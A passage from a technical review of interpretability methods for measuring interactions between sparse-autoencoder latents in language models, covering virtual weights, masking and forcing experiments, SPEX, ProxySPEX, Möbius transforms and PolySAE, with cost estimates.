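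In either case, we can't learn the joint effect from a count of zero, because the sample never shows the output with both latents on. A low probability is also only partly reassuring, since a pair that fires together at the upper bound of 3 in a billion would do so about 3,000 times in a trillion tokens of use. The bound also applies only to text like the sample, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for prompts that switch both latents on.

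### Weighting connections by co-activation

Interpretability researchers already use joint firing to decide which connections inside a model deserve attention. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce what a block of neurons computes. Each latent reads from the model's internal vector along one direction and writes to it along others. If an earlier latent writes in a direction that a later latent reads, it pushes the later latent up or down. The dot product of the two directions measures this push per unit of activation, and the researchers called it a virtual weight. It comes from the trained weights alone, so it is the same on every token. (It describes the effect of one latent on another, which is different from the joint effect of two latents on an output.)

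Millions of latents share a vector with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some virtual weight. Even two latents that never fire together can have a large virtual weight, although it doesn't affect what the model does on ordinary text. The researchers called this interference. Many of the largest virtual weights for a latent that promotes names of games connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

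Their remedy was to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the earlier latent is when the later one is on:

weighted connection = virtual weight × (average of a_i a_j) ÷ (average of a_j),

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the earlier and later latents. If we replace activations with zeros and ones, the multiplier is the fraction of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires. That is 1/512 for independent latents in the running example, 0.195 for the two chess latents, and zero for latents that never fire together. After this change, more of the top connections for the games latent made sense. One of them was a latent for ultimate frisbee.

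The multiplier can also dominate the result. The researchers found that some extremely small virtual weights became strong connections because the two latents fire together so often. The method handles inhibition poorly. If an earlier latent reliably switches a later one off, the two are rarely on together, so the weighted connection is close to zero even though the effect is strong.

In a check on about 150 million tokens, many virtual weights connected pairs of features that never fired together, including a significant share of the largest positive weights. The researchers took this as a sign of interference but not proof, because the sample could have missed the tokens on which those connections matter.

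Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested the idea by measuring effects directly. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. For each weight they estimated its effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions would change without it, averaged over 537 million tokens. For a weight w that leads straight to the score of one next token, this is

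½ w² × (average of a²P(1 − P)),

where a is the activation of the source and P is the probability that the model gives to that token. A large weight therefore scores low if its source is rarely active, or if the token it promotes is never a plausible continuation when the source is active. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from the same token.

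Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness is quite similar to the earlier co-activation scores, which supports using those scores as a low-compute substitute. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's average loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of about 3.4. The calculation takes little compute because a weight has no effect on tokens where its source is off, so a program can score every weight using only the short list of active features for each token.

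It was much harder to tell whether a weight makes the predictions better or worse. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and its average effect is small by comparison. This is the case of large s and small e in the formula for joint effects. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate this average for a random sample of 7,765 weights. They found that 47.6% of the weights helped on average, although some of those averages were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take only about 2.4% of the weights, but that is still 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

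They also improved the treatment of inhibition. For weights from tokens to latents, they recalculated whether the latent would have fired without the weight, so a weight that keeps a latent off can still get a high score. But the score is an average over the sampled text, so a weight that matters only in situations missing from the sample still scores zero.

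## Finding interactions by masking, forcing or fitting

Measuring the joint effect of a single triple of latents from text takes about 13 billion tokens, because we have to wait for all three to fire together. We can avoid the wait by switching chosen latents on or off partway through a run of the model and recording how the output changes. This works because the decoder of a sparse autoencoder accepts any combination of latents. It also lets us choose the distribution of the inputs, instead of using the one found in text.

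### Forcing a few latents on and off

To find the joint effect of k latents in one context, we run the model once for each of their 2^k on/off settings, leave everything else alone, and take the alternating sum of the outputs. A pair takes 4 runs and a triple takes 8.

The joint effect may vary between contexts. If its standard deviation across contexts is 1, repeating the runs on 100 random tokens estimates the average with a standard error of 0.1. This takes 400 runs for a pair and 800 for a triple. Because the latents outside S still fire as they do in text, this average is J_p(S), the same quantity that took 26 million tokens to estimate for a pair.

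Forcing also avoids the bias from correlated latents. When we force a chess latent on, the other chess latents stay as they were.

But forcing takes little compute only for sets we have already chosen. Covering every pair in the running example takes about 2.1 billion runs in a single context. If the latents are independent, sampling takes far fewer runs, because 1.2 billion tokens are enough to measure all those pairs at once and one run of the model can process thousands of tokens.

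The larger risk is that the forced combination never occurs on real text. The later layers were trained only on vectors that text produces, and their response to other vectors can be arbitrary. Forcing both latents of an antipodal pair to be active, for instance, adds two vectors that mostly cancel. A large joint effect from a forced pair might be an artefact of this kind, or it might be the rare trigger an auditor is looking for. We can't tell which from the forced runs alone, so someone has to find a real prompt that turns both latents on.

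The experimenter must also choose the size of the intervention. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, bounds the error of an additive prediction by a sum of terms. One term grows with the size of the intervention, because a larger intervention meets more of the model's nonlinearity. Another grows as the intervention shrinks, because dividing the measured response by a smaller size magnifies any fixed error in it. Erramilli suggests starting with an additive model, testing it on new interventions of the size we care about, and adding pair terms only if they reduce the error. In a test of refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, the additive model explained 98.3% of the variance, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

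### Masking the latents on one token

A more cautious approach is to mask only latents that are already active. This never turns on an inactive latent, and it reduces the number of inputs from 65,536 to the 128 active on a given token. There are still 2^128 possible masks, so we have to sample them. Keeping each latent with probability 1/2 gives the uniform measure, which is reasonable here although it was badly wrong for the whole dictionary.

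Interactions are much cheaper to measure at this rate. With noise s, measuring the average joint effect of k latents to a standard error of e takes about

4^k s²/e²

masks. For s = 1 and e = 0.1, that is 1,600 masks for a pair and 6,400 for a triple, and the same masks serve all 8,128 pairs on the token. Each extra latent in the set multiplies the cost by 4, compared with 512 in text.

Ma and colleagues used this design on the 16 most active latents of each prompt. To remove a latent, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activation vector. They kept everything else, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives exactly the original activation. For each prompt, they ran 384 of the 65,536 possible masks, using 256 to fit the predictions and 128 to test them.

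They also checked whether the near-additivity was specific to the dictionary by replacing the 16 contributions with random rotations of them that span the same space and have the same sum, then masking those instead. The dictionary's own latents were closer to additive in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left a median of 2.2% of the variance unexplained for the latents and 12.0% for the rotations. The weaker interactions among learned latents are encouraging for an auditor who wants a short list.

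Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined several steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Adding pair terms raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.59 to 0.78.

### Why masks and text give different averages

The function f = y_1y_2y_3 is 1 only when all three latents are on. The joint effect of latents 1 and 2 is therefore 1 when latent 3 is on and 0 when it is off. On a token where all three are active, uniform masks keep latent 3 half the time, so the average joint effect of the first two is 1/2. In text, latent 3 is on with probability p = 1/512, so the average is 1/512. In both cases, the on/off coefficient is 1 for the triple and 0 for every pair.

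We can convert between the two averages with Marichal and Mathonet's formula for changing rates:

J_{1/512}({1,2}) = J_{1/2}({1,2}) + (1/512 − 1/2) × J_{1/2}({1,2,3}) = 0.5 − 0.498 = 0.002.

This subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors matter. If our estimate of the triple's joint effect is off by 1%, the answer becomes 0.007 or −0.003. The formula also requires the joint effects of all larger sets that contain the pair. To find the text average, it is usually better to measure it directly, by switching only latents 1 and 2 and leaving each token's other latents unchanged.

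Setting the new rate to 0 in the same formula gives the on/off coefficients:

c(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (−1/2)^(|T|−|S|) J_{1/2}(T).

These coefficients are natural to compare between tokens, because removing latents deletes some on/off terms and leaves the rest unchanged. If a pair's coefficient is 4 on one token, it should be 4 on any other token where both latents are active. If it isn't, the on/off description omits something important, such as the strengths of the latents or the other words in the prompt.

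Randomly masking latents on many random tokens also reproduces the two-step sampling behind the sparse-junta theorem. Each latent is active with probability 1/512 and survives the mask with probability 1/2, so overall it is on with probability 1/1,024. An auditor studying a yes/no output could therefore combine the results from different tokens by the same vote that Dinur and colleagues used to combine their small cubes.

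### Choosing a basis

With all 128 active latents, a model with single and pair terms has 8,257 coefficients, and triples add 341,376 more. Faster methods rely on most of these being close to zero. Whether that is true depends on the expansion:

| Function of m inputs | Non-zero on/off coefficients | Non-zero uniform Fourier coefficients | For m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (all are on) | 1 | 2^m | 1 and 1,024 |
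| OR (at least one is on) | 2^m − 1 | 2^m | 1,023 and 1,024 |
| Parity (an odd number are on) | 2^m − 1 | 2 | 1,023 and 2 |

The on/off expansion works well for a behaviour that requires several latents together. It works poorly when any one of several latents can produce the output on its own, because this is an OR, which takes many terms to expand. We can fix this by expanding in the variables 1 − y_i, which are 1 when latent i is off. OR then has only two terms, because it equals 1 minus the product of the (1 − y_i).

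Noise also affects on/off coefficients more than Fourier coefficients. An on/off coefficient for ten latents is an alternating sum of 1,024 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors of equal size, the error in the sum is 32 times the error in one output. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so its error shrinks as we add more of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates Fourier coefficients first, then converts them into on/off coefficients.

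### SPEX: sorting coefficients into buckets

SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients without checking every set. It assumes that there are few of them and that they belong to small sets. It has three steps:

1. **Sort the coefficients into buckets.** Choose eight random groups of inputs. Each of the 2^8 = 256 ways to pick some of these groups gives a mask, which we build by flipping the inputs of each chosen group in turn. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or buckets. Each bucket is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that overlap the eight groups in the same pattern of odd and even numbers.
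2. **Identify the set in each bucket.** Flip one more fixed group of inputs in all 256 masks and run them again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. If one large coefficient dominates a bucket, each repeat therefore reveals one bit of information about its set. SPEX takes the flipped groups from an error-correcting code, so about 5 log₂ n repeats can identify a set of up to five inputs. For smaller sets, some of the bits can be wrong.
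3. **Separate the collisions.** Do all this for three independent choices of the eight groups. Two large coefficients that share a bucket under one choice will usually be apart under another. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other buckets that contain it, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bucket. This repeats until nothing new appears.

The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n runs, or 27,000 for 128 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. Because the number of runs grows only with log n, the whole dictionary of 65,536 latents would take just 61,000. But each mask would switch on about half the dictionary, which no text does. SPEX can also fail if thousands of pairs interact on one token, because there are so few buckets that most will contain several large coefficients.

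Kang and colleagues masked parts of the model's input, not its latents. They removed words from film reviews and reading-comprehension passages, sentences from groups of Wikipedia articles, and patches from images. On long inputs, their method, SPEX, predicted the model's outputs for new masks up to about 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For one question with 128 sentences of source text, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

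Another test used a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92% of the time. Scoring each word separately attributed most of the error to "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that the interaction was not an artefact of masking, although it doesn't show that all four replacements were necessary.

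### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masks

If a set of three words has a large interaction coefficient in a language model, its pairs usually do too. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues measured this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task in *ProxySPEX* (2025). They took the sets with the largest coefficients, dropped one member at a time, and found that on average more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

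ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of model runs. It runs the model on uniformly random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree first splits on an input that matters by itself, and later splits inside each branch can then reveal which inputs interact with it.

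An exact calculation gives the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, working up from the leaves. At a split on input i, the new coefficient for a set S is half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for S, and the new coefficient for S with i added is half their difference. About 200 coefficients are enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which would be 1,800 to 7,200 for the 128 latents on a token. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. ProxySPEX does worse when large interactions have no smaller ones inside them. Under uniform masks, for example, a tree's first split on either input of an XOR doesn't reduce its error. Changing the masking rate should help, because if we keep each input with probability 0.75, single inputs account for 40% of XOR's variance.

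Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a model, to attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They took three consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 96 heads in total, and set random subsets of the heads to zero. The output was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Running 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one GPU. On their conference poster, Butler and colleagues split the variance in accuracy, as the fitted trees describe it, into three parts:

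| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Half the variance in the last layers therefore comes from interactions, far more than the few percent that Ma and colleagues found for latents in some tasks. The two results are hard to compare because the units, tasks and outputs all differ. The masking procedure may also have added to the within-layer share, because Butler and colleagues compensated for removed heads by scaling up the remaining heads in the same layer. But they did this in all three groups of layers, so it does not obviously explain why the share grows with depth.

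The largest ProxySPEX experiment had 50,000 inputs, nearly as many as the running example. The inputs were the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and each "run" was a classifier trained on a random half of them. Using 300,000 such classifiers from earlier work, ProxySPEX found groups of near-duplicate images that partly substituted for one another, and groups from different classes that helped more together than separately. So a large number of inputs is not in itself an obstacle. Uniform masks make sense for training images because half a dataset is still a normal dataset.

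### Finding on/off terms by removing groups

The sparse Möbius transform is a method for finding the on/off coefficients directly. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) bases it on group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed for finding syphilis among soldiers. Doctors pool blood from many people and test the pool once, and a negative result clears everyone in it. Similarly, removing a group of inputs from a model deletes every on/off term that contains any of them, so the output falls by the sum of those terms. If the terms can't cancel one another, an unchanged output means there are none.

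The function f = 5y_1y_2 + 3y_4, defined on four inputs, outputs 8 when all of them are on. Removing inputs 1 and 2 reduces the output to 3, so the terms that contain either of them add up to 5. Removing either one alone also gives 3, so the 5 comes from terms that contain both. Removing input 3 changes nothing, which rules out every term that contains it.

With K non-zero terms in random positions, the algorithm needs on the order of Kn runs. If every term has at most t inputs, a variant needs on the order of Kt log n runs. These guarantees hold in the limit of many inputs. To check whether real models have few large terms, Kang and colleagues computed every coefficient for three models with about 20 inputs each, including two language models. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly. However, the later SPEX paper reports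 that the algorithm fails in practice because the on/off basis amplifies noise.

The 2026 version by Erginbas and colleagues uses earlier results to choose each test group. It starts with the sum of all the terms, splits it into the terms that contain some member of a test group and those that don't, and discards any part whose sum is zero. It keeps splitting the remaining parts until each contains one term. This takes on the order of Kt log(n/t) runs, which is within a factor of about log K of the fewest that any method could use, and the positions of the terms no longer have to be random. The runs must be done one after another. A second version does them in batches but needs about t times as many.

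Discarding parts whose sum is zero is only safe if terms never cancel. XOR's on/off terms are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to 0 when both inputs are on, so the algorithm stops without finding anything. Exact cancellation should be rare for real-valued outputs, but the method also assumes noise-free outputs, and small effects in a language model may rarely be exactly zero. Erginbas and colleagues tested the method on networks of logic gates and chemical reactions, where the outputs are exact.

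For 128 active latents on one token, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Remove every single latent and every pair | 8,257 |
| Remove every triple as well | 350,000 |
| SPEX, for sets of up to five latents | 27,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,800 to 7,200 |
| Adaptive Möbius transform, for 1,000 terms of up to three latents | 16,000, times an unknown constant |

If only pairs matter, we hardly need these algorithms, since removing every pair takes just 8,257 runs. They save far more runs when we look for triples and larger sets. No published test of these algorithms masked dictionary latents. Ma and colleagues did mask them, but they used only 16 latents, few enough to fit all the pair terms by ordinary least squares.

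### PolySAE: fitting interactions in the decoder

Koromilas and colleagues fit interactions while training the dictionary, with no masking or forcing. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, so each latent still reads one direction of the activation vector. Its decoder adds a vector for each product of two or three latents' strengths:

reconstruction = b + Σ a_i z_i + Σ b_ij z_i z_j + Σ g_ijk z_i z_j z_k.

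Learning a separate vector for each pair would be impractical. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 Small each vector has 768 entries, for a total of about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead compresses the latents' strengths into 64 numbers, squares each one, and uses the squares to scale 64 output directions. The triple terms use cubes in the same way. Every pair must therefore share the same 64 output directions, which is known as a low-rank constraint. In GPT-2 Small, the extra terms increase the number of parameters by only about 3%. (Squaring also produces terms in a single latent's z_i². These make its effect curve with strength, and are not interactions.)

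Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four models with three kinds of sparse dictionary, and tested how well the single best latent predicted labels such as a text's language or topic. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 points. Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models, had the smallest gains, between 1 and 5 points.

Adding interaction terms did not improve reconstruction. The error was higher than the ordinary dictionary's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, and the differences were all small. The benefit of the terms is that they make the single latents cleaner, perhaps because the products absorb some of the variation with context. Since both kinds of dictionary reconstruct the vectors about equally well, whether "Starbucks" is one latent or an interaction between two is partly a choice of description.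 That choice affects how many interactions an auditor lists.

The learned interactions seem sparse. Among roughly 50 million pairs of the most active latents, about 292,000 had non-negligible strength, an average of 58 partners per latent. GPT-4o mini scored 70,000 of these pairs on how well they matched a concept made from the two parts, and gave 12% a score above 0.9 out of 1.

The strength of these interactions had almost no correlation with how often the latents fire together. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactions capture how concepts combine, and examples like "Starbucks" support that reading. But the low-rank constraint may be partly responsible for the weak correlation. About a million numbers determine the strengths of all 134 million pairs, so two latents can receive a strong interaction because each interacts with similar partners, even if the two never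 fire together.

All of these results concern the activation vector at one layer. A product term can help rebuild that vector even if later layers don't use it. Koromilas and colleagues also ran a steering test. For 21 of 27 concepts, PolySAE's directions moved GPT-2's output further towards the combined concept than an ordinary dictionary's did. But they steered with the sum of the two single-latent directions and left out the pair term, so the test is evidence for the quality of the latents, not for the learned interaction. To test the interaction itself, we could force the "star" and "coffee" latents on and off in all four combinations, with and without their pair term, and compare the joint effects on the model's score for "Starbucks".
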